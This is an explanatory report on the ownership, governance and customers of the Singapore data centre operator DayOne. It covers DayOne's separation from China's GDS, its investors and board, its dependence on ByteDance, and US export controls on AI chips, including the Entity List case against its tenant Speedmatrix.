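# DayOne Data Centers: who owns it, who runs it, and whether it counts as Chinese

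## How the overseas business of GDS became DayOne, and who owns it now

DayOne Data Centers builds and runs large data centres in Asia and Europe. It is headquartered in Singapore and began in 2022 as the overseas business of GDS Holdings, a Shanghai-based operator listed on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. GDS runs more than 100 data centres and serves the major Chinese cloud and internet companies, according to Asia Tech Review's profile *DayOne*. DayOne has operated separately from GDS since January 2025, though GDS still owns a minority of its shares.

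DayOne is in the wholesale data centre business. It rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt, and tenants install and run their own computers. Contracts usually last 10 to 15 years, and tenants pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it, according to *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), an account of DayOne's share-sale documents by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. By September 2026 the company had about 962 megawatts in service and another 1,328 under construction, across ten markets.

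A data centre company's nationality matters because the United States requires a licence to supply the most advanced AI chips to a Chinese buyer. The requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as well as where the chips will be located. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, also keeps the Entity List, which names companies that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. Because a data centre operator houses other people's servers, questions arise about its tenants as well as its owners.

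### From subsidiary to separate company

GDS acquired its first South-East Asian sites in 2021, in the Malaysian state of Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, both near Singapore. According to 智东西, it registered a company named DigitalLand Holdings on 18 May 2022 to hold all its data centres outside mainland China, including those in Hong Kong. Like GDS, DigitalLand is a Cayman Islands company. It did business from Singapore as GDS International, but its legal name was still DigitalLand Holdings in October 2024, when GDS Holdings' *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2024) included the contract for DigitalLand's second sale of shares to outside investors.

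The separation happened through share sales. When a company issues new shares to outsiders, the existing owner keeps the same number of shares but owns a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. GDS International raised its first round, Series A, in 2024. Asia Tech Review puts it at US$587 million and names Hillhouse and Boyu Capital among the investors. After the round, GDS still held a majority, with 52.7%.

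When DayOne's Series B round closed at the end of 2024, GDS's share fell from 52.7% to 35.6% and DayOne went from being a subsidiary of GDS to being an investment, according to 观点网's *万国数据旗下DayOne传保密提交美国IPO申请拟集资约50亿美元* (2026). After this change, known as deconsolidation, GDS stopped adding DayOne's revenue and debts to its own and began to record only its share of DayOne's profit or loss.

If GDS neither bought nor sold any shares, the drop in its stake from 52.7% to 35.6% means the new investors bought about 32% of the company. The old shares make up 35.6 ÷ 52.7, or about 68%, of the new total, and the rest are new shares.

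That assumption can be roughly checked. DoNews' *万国数据474亿有息负债压顶，靠DayOne赚了30亿、AI算力爆发主营利润却下滑* puts DayOne's value at US$9.4 billion after the first US$2 billion of Series C, or about US$7.4 billion before the new money. DayOne priced Series C at double the previous round, so Series B should have valued the company at around US$3.7 billion, and 32% of that is US$1.2 billion. DayOne (2024) put Series A and Series B together at approximately US$1.9 billion, which leaves about US$0.7 billion for Series A. That is somewhat above Asia Tech Review's figure (the round may have grown after it was first announced), but close enough to suggest that GDS lost its majority because DayOne issued new shares, not because GDS sold its own.

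Whether GDS lost control along with its majority depends on how control is defined. The Series B contract defines it as the power to direct a company's business, management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. A holder is presumed to have control if it has more than half the votes or can choose most of the board. At 35.6%, GDS no longer met the first condition, assuming votes followed shares. On the second, DayOne said at its launch that independent directors from its investors made up more than half the board, although William Huang, the founder and chairman of GDS, was also DayOne's chairman. A holder could also have control without meeting either condition, since the definition includes power held "by contract or otherwise". The definition binds only the parties to the contract, and a government may use its own.

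The same contract defines the company's business as developing and operating data centres and leasing capacity in them. It excludes cloud services and the leasing of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Investors in 2024 were therefore buying into a company that leases out data centre capacity rather than one that owns chips.

On 1 January 2025, GDS International renamed itself DayOne and declared itself an independent group. The launch announcement listed four backers: SoftBank Vision Fund, the technology fund of Japan's SoftBank; Kenneth Griffin, head of the American investment firm Citadel; Coatue Management of New York; and Baupost Group of Boston. Hillhouse and Boyu were not listed, although both had invested in the Series A round.

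Both absent firms, Hillhouse and Boyu, have Chinese roots. Zhang Lei, a Chinese investor, founded Hillhouse in Beijing in 2005, and the firm became known for its stakes in Chinese internet companies. Boyu is a private-equity firm that has also invested mainly in China. These origins are weaker evidence of Chinese ownership than GDS's are, because a fund manager mostly invests other people's money, and some of that money is American (Yale University's endowment supplied Hillhouse's starting capital). But the manager still decides how to vote the shares, which may matter more for control than whose money bought them.

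### Series C and the new largest shareholders

A year after the launch, on 5 January 2026, DayOne (2026) announced agreements to raise over US$2.0 billion, more than it had raised in both earlier rounds combined. The agreements included Coatue as lead investor and Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund, the Indonesia Investment Authority, as a new shareholder. The fund had set up a joint venture with the business in 2023. The company described the other buyers only as institutions from the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific.

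The round then more than doubled, and on 5 June 2026 DayOne (2026) announced its final closing at US$4.5 billion. Coatue and Hillhouse, "now DayOne's two largest shareholders", led the round, and Achi Capital Partners was another new investor. The January announcement did not name Hillhouse. It may have bought much of its stake in the enlarged part of the round, but it could equally have been one of the unnamed institutions in January. 智东西 dates US$1.3 billion of the money to 2025 and US$3.2 billion to 2026, so some of it arrived before the company said anything in public.

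GDS Holdings (2026) reported in its quarterly results that DayOne bought back US$385 million of its ordinary shares from GDS at the Series C price during the first quarter of 2026. Until then, GDS's percentage had fallen because other investors bought in, not because GDS sold shares.

DayOne publicly filed its F-1, the registration document for a US share sale, in October 2026. According to 智东西's report on the filing, entities related to Coatue and to Hillhouse each hold about 19.5%, and GDS holds about 19.4%. No single owner is close to a majority. Other shareholders hold the remaining 41.6%, and they should include the Indonesian fund and the other named backers, if those investors have kept their shares. 智东西 gives no separate figure for Boyu.

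How much of DayOne is Chinese-owned therefore depends heavily on whether Hillhouse counts as Chinese. GDS's 19.4% is the only other large block with a clear Chinese owner. Including Hillhouse, because of its founder and history, brings the total to about 39%, before adding whatever Boyu has kept. That 39% is not a majority, but GDS and Hillhouse could be hard to outvote if they voted together and the remaining shares were scattered among many holders. No published account of the shareholdings mentions an agreement between them to do so.

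### Why the figures for GDS's stake differ

Published figures for GDS's stake in DayOne range from over half to under a fifth, mostly because they refer to different dates. The first two figures below are from 观点网, and the third is an estimate from Caillavet (2026), *Data Centre Operator DayOne Buying Back $385M in Shares From GDS*. The fourth is from GDS Holdings itself, and the last is 智东西's reading of the F-1.

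| Date | What had just happened | GDS's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Series A | 52.7% |
| End of 2024 | Series B | 35.6% |
| January 2026 | First part of Series C agreed, with the buyback | about 24% (estimate) |
| 29 April 2026 | Series C enlarged | about 19.9% |
| October 2026 | F-1 filed, after the final closing of Series C | about 19.4% |

Some coverage of DayOne's ownership is out of date. An August 2026 article by 观点网 gives GDS's stake as 35.6% and omits the buyback and Series C, so a reader would think the stake is almost twice its real size. *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS' Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026) still called DayOne the overseas unit of GDS in June, although GDS by then owned less than a fifth of it. GDS describes DayOne as "an independent Singapore-headquartered hyperscale data center platform" in which it has a minority investment. That is accurate about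 the shares, and a company in GDS's position would also want to describe DayOne this way.

A smaller disagreement, over whether GDS held 24% or 25% in early 2026, seems to come from the buyback. Before Series C, DayOne was valued at US$7.4 billion, so GDS's 35.6% was worth about US$2.63 billion. GDS then sold US$385 million of shares, leaving about US$2.25 billion, which is consistent with its own statement that its remaining stake was worth over US$2.2 billion at the Series C price. That is 24% of DayOne's US$9.4 billion valuation. If that total still includes the shares DayOne bought back, removing them lowers it to about US$9.0 billion and raises GDS's stake to just under 25%.

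Extending the calculation also accounts for the F-1 figure. The later instalments of Series C added roughly US$2.5 billion, which raises the total to about US$11.5 billion and reduces GDS's stake to 19.5%, close to the reported 19.4%. These estimates use rounded press figures, and shares issued to staff would change them slightly. Even so, GDS is unlikely to have made any large sale beyond the one it announced. A claim that GDS owned "24 to 25%" was reasonable in January 2026 but out of date by the end of April.

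### What the stake still gives GDS

A fifth of the shares does not automatically mean a fifth of the votes. The Series B contract leaves several matters to a separate shareholders' deed, including who counts as a "Major Shareholder". Such deeds normally set out board seats and which decisions need a particular owner's consent. Neither of two accounts of the F-1, by 智东西 and by 郑 (2026) in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*, reports a veto for GDS, but that does not show that GDS has none. Founding shareholders commonly hold vetoes over a sale of the company or a change to its constitution, and DayOne would look less independent if GDS had kept many of them.

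Huang has the largest say in how GDS uses whatever votes it has in DayOne. GDS told the Hong Kong exchange in its 2024 announcement that it is "controlled through weighted voting rights", meaning that some of its shares carry extra votes and their holder can exert significant influence over shareholders' resolutions regardless of how the other owners vote. Huang holds those shares, so he has more influence over GDS than his number of shares would indicate. Through GDS, he also has influence over DayOne, in addition to any that comes from DayOne shares he may own personally.

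DayOne's working ties with GDS have been weakening. At its launch DayOne claimed autonomy in governance, operations, finance and technology, but it was not yet fully autonomous. GDS still had an arrangement to support DayOne's customers, which DayOne later paid to end. 智东西 lists that settlement, along with share awards, as a main reason for DayOne's wider losses in 2025 and the first half of 2026, which means the arrangement outlived the formal separation. This support would have mattered commercially, since DayOne's main customer, ByteDance, was a GDS customer first.

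The cost of the settlement is less clear. GDS reported about RMB429 million (US$62 million) of one-time revenue in the first quarter of 2026 without identifying its source. A payment from DayOne would fit the timing, and DayOne's loss for the first half of the year grew by a similar amount, from US$13.5 million to US$81.9 million. This evidence is circumstantial, and other explanations are possible.

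The strongest remaining link between the two companies is financial, and most of the money goes to GDS in Shanghai. DoNews calculates that GDS booked about RMB3.1 billion from DayOne in the first half of 2026, when GDS's total net profit was RMB3.43 billion. Part of this came from the buyback, and the rest was a "dilution gain", which arises when new investors pay more per share than the value at which GDS carries its stake. GDS then owns a smaller percentage of a much richer company, and it must record the increase in the value of its stake as income. Hardly any of the RMB3.1 billion was a share of DayOne's earnings, because DayOne was losing money.

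So GDS has a large financial interest in DayOne's success. Each new investor who pays a high price adds to GDS's profits while reducing its percentage stake, which gives GDS a reason to accept further dilution. This financial interest does not give GDS any means to instruct DayOne's managers, so the profit figure is not evidence of control.

### The share sale that did not happen

A stock-market listing would have reduced GDS's stake further. The press reported in August 2026 that DayOne had filed for one confidentially, and by late September it was aiming to list as soon as November, according to Reuters' *Data centre IPO hopefuls brave tougher market as investor scrutiny grows* (2026). DayOne made its registration statement (Form F-1) public on 5 October. The plan was for a Nasdaq listing that could raise up to US$5 billion at a valuation of US$20 billion, according to Loke's *Singapore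 data centre operator DayOne files for US IPO* (2026). If all of the US$5 billion had come from new shares, and the US$20 billion had included that money, the new shares would have made up a quarter of the company and GDS's stake would have fallen from 19.4% to about 14.6%.

The market then weakened. The Australian data-centre company Firmus shelved a US$5 billion offering on 9 October, and AirTrunk, a data-centre operator owned by the American investment firm Blackstone, postponed a listing in Singapore. 郑 reports that by 21 October DayOne was considering a smaller sale of US$2.5 billion to US$3 billion, or a delay. In November it put the plan on hold. 信報's *新加坡數據中心運營商DayOne傳暫緩美國IPO計劃* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, attributes the decision to investors' doubts that AI infrastructure valuations could last, and does not mention DayOne's Chinese connections as a cause. DayOne could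 revive the sale in 2027 if conditions improve. According to 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划*, people close to the talks said on 20 November that DayOne had not made a final decision.

While DayOne stays private, its owners' agreements with one another matter more. Investors in all three rounds hold mainly convertible preferred shares, which can be converted into ordinary shares and are paid out before them if the company is wound up or sold. 郑 puts the preferred shares on DayOne's balance sheet at US$6.36 billion in June 2026, nearly everything the company has raised from shareholders. GDS sold back ordinary shares, so if the rest of its holding is also ordinary, it would be paid after Coatue and Hillhouse.

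If DayOne has not listed by the end of 2030, a qualifying majority of the preferred shareholders can require it to begin a formal exit process, meaning an organised way for them to get their money out. 郑 points out that this does not give them the right to demand repayment of their full investment. Exit processes often lead to the sale of a company, which could replace DayOne's present owners with new ones.

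DayOne may need fresh capital well before then. In the first half of 2026 it spent US$3.11 billion on equipment, land and construction, about six times its revenue, while its operations generated only US$14 million in cash. Loans can cover part of the gap. The company arranged a facility of 15 billion Malaysian ringgit in October and a Hong Kong loan of about US$237 million in November. If it sells more shares privately, GDS's stake will fall again, from the 19.4% given in the F-1, unless GDS buys some of them.

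## Who runs DayOne: Jamie Khoo, William Huang and the board

Jamie Khoo, DayOne's chief executive, spent about ten years at GDS before taking over its overseas business. She trained as an accountant at the National University of Singapore and later took an MBA at the University of Hull. Before GDS she worked in Singapore for Baker Hughes, an American oil-services company, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young, and for the Chinese arm of the engineering group ABB. She also held several posts at ST Telemedia, a Singaporean investor in telecoms and data centres, where she dealt with finance and overseas investments.

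Khoo joined GDS in 2014 as deputy chief financial officer and rose to chief operating officer. In March 2024, as the Series A round closed, GDS made her chief executive of DigitalLand, the company that became DayOne, and she gave up her post at GDS. GDS still owned more than half of the business at the time. The investors who have since bought most of the shares have kept her as chief executive, and she joined the board in 2026.

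Khoo may have come to GDS through her former employer, Singapore's ST Telemedia. Its affiliate STT Garnet owned 26.2% of GDS's Class A shares (the ordinary shares that most investors hold) in March 2026, far more than GDS's founder, William Huang. But she worked in Huang's management team for a decade. Her biography on DayOne's *Leadership* page leaves out GDS, though it lists ST Telemedia, ABB, Ernst & Young and Baker Hughes as former employers. None of the other eight executives' biographies mentions GDS either. One of the eight, Jimmy Yu, "joined DayOne in 2021", a year before GDS registered the company, so GDS presumably hired him.

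Khoo's public statements are mostly about growth. Marques Lima reports in *PTC'25* that she was already discussing a possible stock-market listing in early 2025, at an industry conference in Honolulu. On DayOne's *About us* page, she explains the company's name as "a mindset of respecting each day as an opportunity". In June 2026 she spoke of expanding into new markets and deepening "relationships with our capital partners". DayOne's expansion strategy is to build ahead of demand where large tenants struggle to find capacity. The company began by treating Singapore, Johor and Batam as a single data centre corridor, and it now describes that approach as a blueprint for opening other markets.

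In these statements Khoo presents DayOne as an international company by pointing to its markets and investors, and she does not discuss GDS. Huang made a more direct claim of independence when DayOne launched in January 2025, saying the change "goes beyond operational independence". He was then chairman of both companies, so his claim is weak evidence.

### Huang gives up the chair

DayOne credits Huang as its founder, but he at first shared the chairmanship with Lim Ah Doo, the chairman of the Singaporean food and agriculture company Olam Group. Lim became co-chairman shortly before DayOne launched, and he still had that title in July 2025, according to a News Hub Asia photo caption.

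Neither company seems to have announced when Huang stopped being chairman, but DayOne's press releases narrow down the date. On 11 February 2026, DayOne (2026) quoted Huang as chairman in a release about a new adviser. On 29 May, DayOne (2026) quoted Lim as chairman in a release announcing a new director, Nicolas Aguzin. DayOne's website still listed Huang as chairman on 30 May, probably because nobody had updated it.

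The most likely date is around 20 May, when Lim left the GDS board. He had been an independent director and chairman of the audit committee there since August 2014. GDS's *Resignation and Appointment of Independent Director and Audit Committee Chair* (2026) attributes his resignation from GDS to "personal reasons". DayOne gave no public reason for replacing Huang.

The planned US listing is a plausible explanation. DayOne had filed confidentially by August, and preparations for a share sale of that size usually take months. A company about to sell shares to American investors would have good reason to want a chairman who was not also running a Chinese company. Lim's position was awkward too. When DayOne bought back shares from GDS early in 2026, he was chairman of GDS's audit committee and, as far as published titles show, co-chairman of DayOne. Audit committees normally review dealings between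 related businesses, such as this buyback. Lim may well have stood aside from the decision, but lawyers preparing a listing would want to end the arrangement.

### What Huang still does at GDS

Huang remains a non-executive director of DayOne, so he sits on the board but doesn't manage the business. He was still both chairman and chief executive of GDS in August 2026, according to the company's *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), in which he said he was "very excited about the opportunities in China".

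Huang's formal power at GDS grew in the same months that he stepped back at DayOne. He owns only about 2.8% of GDS, and his power comes from the extra votes on his Class B shares. On 10 March 2026, GDS shareholders agreed to raise the votes on each Class B share from 20 to 50. At 50 votes each, his 46 million or so shares carry roughly 2.3 billion votes, against about 1.6 billion for everyone else. GDS (2026) puts his voting power at 57.9% and calls him its sole controlling shareholder.

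Huang's extra votes count only in electing a majority of GDS's directors and in changing the company's constitution in ways that would harm Class B holders. On anything else he has 2.8% of the votes, and STT Garnet has 26.3%. His votes on directors matter more because the directors run the company. Even before the vote, Huang could appoint six of GDS's eleven directors by written notice. He keeps these rights only while he owns at least 2.75% of GDS, subject to some exclusions, so he can sell few shares without losing them.

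GDS's reason for the change was that some of its mainland customers, which include banks and internet platforms, had said that for certain parts of their business they would use only data centre companies controlled by Chinese nationals or entities. GDS's *Notice of General Meeting of Holders of the Series B Preferred Shares* describes Huang as a Chinese national and presents the extra votes as a way to make Chinese control of GDS clearer. Although GDS is a Cayman Islands company with a large Singaporean shareholder, it is under Chinese control by its own account, which supports counting its stake in DayOne as Chinese.

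DayOne has had the opposite incentive. Its largest owners include an American investment firm, and it wanted to list in New York. GDS helped by describing its holding in DayOne as "passive" in the March announcement, which normally means an investor takes no part in management. But DayOne's last release before that, a month earlier, still named GDS's chief executive, William Huang, as DayOne's chairman. GDS could reply that Huang held the post as founder and not on its behalf, but the description became easier to defend once Lim had replaced him.

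### The board in late November 2026

DayOne listed seven directors in late November 2026 but did not say which shareholder had nominated each of them. 郑's account of the F-1 does not identify the nominating shareholders either. The last column therefore shows each director's known connection with GDS, which does not necessarily mean that GDS nominated them.

| Director | Role at DayOne | Background | Connection with GDS |
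|---|---|---|---|
| Lim Ah Doo | Non-executive chairman | Chairman of Olam Group (as of January 2025) | Independent director, August 2014 to May 2026 |
| Jamie Khoo | Chief executive and executive director | Accountant; formerly at ST Telemedia, ABB and Ernst & Young | Executive, 2014 to March 2024 |
| Satoshi Andy Okada | Non-executive director | Not given by DayOne | Director until mid-2026 |
| William Huang | Non-executive director | Founder of GDS and DayOne | Chairman and chief executive |
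| Nicolas Aguzin | Non-executive director | Head of the Hong Kong stock exchange, 2021 to 2024; previously at J.P. Morgan | None known |
| Timothy Chen | Non-executive director | Not given by DayOne | None known |
| Douglas Farrell | Non-executive director | Not given by DayOne | None known |

Four of DayOne's seven directors have worked for GDS or sat on its board, but only Huang was on the list of directors that GDS published in August. Whether GDS people dominate DayOne's board depends on whether former ones count. Former colleagues may well share habits and loyalties, and two of the three left GDS only this year. But a director who has resigned from GDS no longer owes it any duty and does not depend on Huang for a seat there.

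GDS and DayOne seem to have been separating their boards deliberately. Okada was a GDS director on 20 May 2026 but had left by 13 August, so he and Lim both left GDS within about three months. Both kept their seats at DayOne.

Gary Wojtaszek seems to have done the opposite, leaving DayOne's board and staying on GDS's. He is an American data centre executive who ran CyrusOne, a US company that agreed in 2017 to buy about 10% of GDS, and he has been a GDS director since 2018. In a 2026 interview with Asia Times, he said he had been on DayOne's board "since its establishment" and called himself a long-standing friend of Huang. He was still a GDS director in August, but he was not on DayOne's November list. He probably left DayOne's board between the interview and late November, although DayOne does not appear to have announced it. If he did leave, Huang is the only person who has kept roles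 at both companies.

Aguzin is the clearest example of a newcomer who had no past role at GDS. He spent more than 30 years at J.P. Morgan, where he ran the Asia-Pacific business, before becoming chief executive of the Hong Kong exchange. He also sits on the boards of the Latin American companies Mercado Libre, Globant and Pampa Energía. Running the exchange involves a lot of work with mainland companies and officials, so a determined critic could count it as a Chinese connection, but it gives GDS no influence over him. DayOne said his appointment added capital-markets expertise, which fits a company that was preparing to list.

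### Advisers without votes

DayOne also has a three-member advisory board. Ken Miyauchi is a director of SoftBank Group and a former chief executive of its telecoms company, SoftBank Corp. Bob McCooey is a vice chairman of Nasdaq, the exchange where DayOne planned to list. Greg Norman, the Australian golfer and businessman, joined in February 2026 to help with partnerships and external relations.

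Advisers do not vote on board decisions, so they cannot dismiss a chief executive or block a sale. But some articles count DayOne's advisers as directors, which makes the board look more American and Japanese than it is. Asia Tech Review includes a former SoftBank chief executive and a Nasdaq executive on the board, and also wrongly says that Huang still chairs both companies. DayOne encouraged the confusion about advisers by introducing Lim, Miyauchi and McCooey together as "three esteemed board leaders" in its launch announcement.

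### A finance chief from Hillhouse

Most of the managers who report to Khoo came from outside GDS. Luis Canepari, who oversees construction and operations, was chief operating officer of Compass Datacenters, an American company. Matthew Pullen, who runs the Nordic and Middle Eastern business, built up European operations for CyrusOne, the company Wojtaszek once led. Yu worked on Amazon's data centres in Asia before 2021.

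Two senior appointments matter more for the question of independence. On 30 June 2026 DayOne (2026) named Yan Chengkang as chief financial officer. Yan had been a managing director at Hillhouse, working on private-equity and infrastructure investments, mainly in South-East Asia, after a decade at the American investment firm KKR. The announcement came 25 days after DayOne described Hillhouse as one of its two largest shareholders. Yan oversees capital planning, investments, the company's cash and its dealings with investors.

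Yan's appointment moves DayOne's finances further from GDS and closer to Hillhouse. Large investors often place someone they trust in the finance job, and Hillhouse may have done so here, although DayOne did not say that Hillhouse had proposed Yan. Khoo may also have wanted someone who already knew the business from the investor's side. A chief financial officer has a duty to the whole company, regardless of past employers. The link to Hillhouse would be stronger if Yan still had a financial interest in its funds, which the announcement does not address. Readers who count Hillhouse as Chinese can see the appointment as replacing one Chinese connection with another, while those who don't can see it as evidence that GDS has lost influence.

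The chief legal officer, Daniel Fertig, joined from the New York law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, where he was a partner in the Hong Kong office. He has nearly 25 years' experience in share sales, corporate governance and compliance with US securities law. He is responsible for regulatory matters at DayOne, presumably including export controls, but nothing in his published record suggests that he specialised in them. His appointment looks like preparation for a US listing, and is weaker evidence about who directs DayOne's managers.

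### What the board can show about control

A shareholder meets the Series B contract's board test for control if it can choose four of DayOne's seven directors. Huang is the only director who now holds office at GDS, whose 19.4% stake would suggest about one seat (19.4% of seven is 1.4). If GDS also nominated Lim and Okada, it would have three. To reach four, it would also need the right to fill Khoo's seat, but chief executives usually sit on a board because of their job. The November list therefore makes it unlikely, though still possible, that GDS can appoint a majority.

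The list does not label any director as independent or link one to Coatue or Hillhouse, the two largest shareholders. It therefore does not show whether the investors' independent directors still hold the majority DayOne claimed at its launch. Chen and Farrell may represent the two firms. If they do not, the firms may have no board seats and may rely on contractual rights instead. Some of those rights, such as the preferred shareholders' power to demand an exit process, do not depend on a board seat.

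The word "independent" can also mislead. In company law and stock-exchange rules, it usually means that a director, regardless of nationality, has no job or close business tie that would interfere with judging the managers. Lim counted as independent throughout his time on the GDS board, when Huang could already appoint a majority of the directors.

Huang may also have personal influence that a list of names doesn't show. Khoo worked under him for ten years and Lim sat on his board for nearly twelve, so either might take his advice seriously, though neither has to follow it. Huang now has one of seven board votes at DayOne and no management job there, so he needs at least three other directors to agree with him to win a vote. Whether GDS can appoint or remove any of those three depends on the shareholders' deed.

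## DayOne's Chinese customers

More than two-thirds of DayOne's revenue comes from a single customer, almost certainly ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok. This ties DayOne to China more than any of its shareholders or directors do, although a customer has no vote on how the company is run.

DayOne's customers matter for export controls because they, not DayOne, bring the chips. A customer may use its chips itself or rent them to someone else over the internet as a cloud company. One data hall can therefore involve three companies: the landlord, the owner of the chips and the user. Whether the landlord is American or Chinese doesn't determine whether any of the users are Chinese.

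### ByteDance and Oracle

DayOne disclosed in its F-1 that its largest customer provided 69.4% of revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to 郑. The filing describes this customer as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform, but does not name it. The Information, an American technology news site, identified it as ByteDance, citing people familiar with the matter. This is probably right, because few other companies fit the description and ByteDance had been a customer of GDS since 2020.

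DayOne's revenue was US$484 million in 2025 and US$512 million in the first half of 2026. ByteDance therefore paid it about US$336 million in 2025 and US$354 million in the next six months. ByteDance's share of revenue hardly changed because its payments grew about as fast as other customers'.

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, was the second-largest customer in the first half of 2026, with about 15% of revenue, 智东西 reports. The remaining customers together accounted for roughly 16%, or US$81 million. Oracle's share may include Chinese use, because the figures count revenue by who pays DayOne and Oracle rents computing to other companies. TikTok has been an Oracle cloud customer for years.

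ByteDance is a large enough customer to influence DayOne without owning any shares. DayOne has good reason to build where ByteDance wants capacity and to avoid disputes with it. But ByteDance's long contracts commit it to paying for the capacity it has already rented, so it has more bargaining power over new sites than over existing ones.

### A smaller share of future business

ByteDance accounts for a much smaller share of DayOne's booked capacity than of its revenue. By September 2026, ByteDance had committed to 838 megawatts at sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, according to 智东西. That is about 36% of the 2,300 megawatts in total bookings that DayOne (2026) reported in October.

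智东西 also reports that ByteDance will account for less than 50% of commitments in 2027. The two figures are compatible, because the 2,300 megawatts include buildings that DayOne has not finished and may not finish in 2027. ByteDance's 838 megawatts are less than half of any total above 1,676 megawatts.

The difference between 69% and 36% is mostly due to timing. At the end of June 2026, DayOne was charging customers for 666 megawatts. If ByteDance's share of that capacity matched its share of revenue, it was paying for about 460 megawatts and had around 380 still to come. All other customers were paying for about 205 megawatts and had more than 1,250 to come. This split is rough because DayOne passes on electricity costs according to use, so a tenant with busy servers pays more per megawatt than one with half-empty halls.

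If the other customers take up their capacity on schedule, DayOne will depend much less on ByteDance by the end of the decade, but not necessarily less on China. 智东西 puts the number of customers behind the bookings at between 7 and 15, and most of them are not publicly known. Firmus, the Australian company that shelved its own share sale in October, is working with DayOne on a 360-megawatt AI campus in Batam. If DayOne counts the whole campus as booked, it would make up about a quarter of the bookings that are not ByteDance's. The rest could belong to American cloud companies, Chinese ones or both.

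### What ByteDance does with the capacity

ByteDance's 838 megawatts are for video services and e-commerce transactions, according to 智东西. The outlet gives no specific source for this, although it lists The Information, DayOne and Reuters as sources for the article as a whole. The claim is plausible because TikTok is very popular in South-East Asia, and users' spending on its shopping service, TikTok Shop, more than quadrupled in 2022. A service of that size needs a lot of servers near its users.

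The purpose also matters legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, exempts commercial recommender systems. These programs choose which video or product to show a user next, and TikTok depends on one.

But outsiders can't easily check how ByteDance uses the servers. Large recommender systems can run on the same chips that train language models, and ByteDance does both kinds of work (it also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots). It could switch a hall of such chips from one to the other by loading different software. DayOne might notice a change in the hall's power use, since training tends to keep chips close to full load for weeks, but it does not run the servers and would not normally see what is on them.

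Outsiders have even less information. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of large AI data centres, lists the owner of the chips at DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor as unknown. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 473 megawatts of power for computers and as much computing capacity as 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The actual number of chips would be lower, because Epoch AI thinks some of them are B300s, a newer and more powerful model.

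Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite and drone images, company statements, a model that infers power from the size of the cooling equipment, and assumptions about which chips were available at the time. The power figure has a physical basis because cooling equipment is visible from above. The chip figure is less certain because the images can't show whether a building holds H100s, B300s, or ordinary servers. Epoch AI left out the three oldest buildings and treated the newer ones as AI facilities because the second phase of the campus was reportedly the first in the region able to support large-scale AI computing.

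About half of the estimate is also a projection. Epoch AI put the campus at 240 megawatts in April 2026, when four more buildings looked almost complete. It assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity, which brought the total to 473 megawatts by 2 October. DayOne's numbers give the projection some support, because the capacity it charges for across all its markets rose from 666 megawatts at the end of June to more than 1,000 by mid-October.

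Epoch AI's cost estimate suggests that DayOne does not own the chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of the campus and its equipment at US$17.9 billion, but according to 郑, DayOne's total assets were US$12.8 billion in June. Someone else must have paid for much of the equipment, as expected under the wholesale business model.

ByteDance probably rents some of the newer Nusajaya buildings. On the rough split above, all the other customers combined were paying for about 205 megawatts across DayOne's ten markets at the end of June, less than the 240 megawatts Epoch AI had already counted in those buildings alone. The numbers are too approximate to prove it. Even if ByteDance is there, it may be using a cloud company's chips, or running servers much less powerful than Epoch AI assumes.

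### Speedmatrix and the Entity List

Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company and a far smaller tenant than ByteDance, brought DayOne close to a US export-control investigation. It rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, about 2% of the 962 that DayOne had in service in September. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed International, a Singaporean "neocloud" (a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips). Like DayOne, Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese business, in its case the games company 7Road.

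The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export-control violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to it. That month US agents inspected a site with the Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the case. The two departments published this timeline on 17 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

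Six days later BIS filed a rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, that put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny quotes the reason as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorised users. BIS did not state that any diversion had happened. The standard for listing a company is much lower than for a criminal conviction, and Bot Mutiny found no report of charges against Megaspeed.

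Megaspeed had already said that verifiable evidence did not support press reports about its chip business. It also hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. Another of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would use all legal means to protect its rights.

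By default, BIS will refuse licences to supply the seven companies with goods covered by US export rules. A building in Johor is not a US export, so the listing did not clearly require DayOne to evict its tenant. But the rules cover much ordinary US-made equipment as well as chips, and a landlord that maintains a tenant's data halls could breach them unintentionally.

Malaysia gave DayOne a more direct reason to act. On 24 November, the trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven firms (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Only Speedmatrix and MSFusion were listed under Malaysia on the US entity list (The Star, 2026, *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list*).

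DayOne began contacting its lenders the same day. It told them it would formally end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed M'sia unit after US chip curbs* (2026). That deadline would fall in late February 2027. The account comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Reuters, in *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), said it could not immediately verify it.

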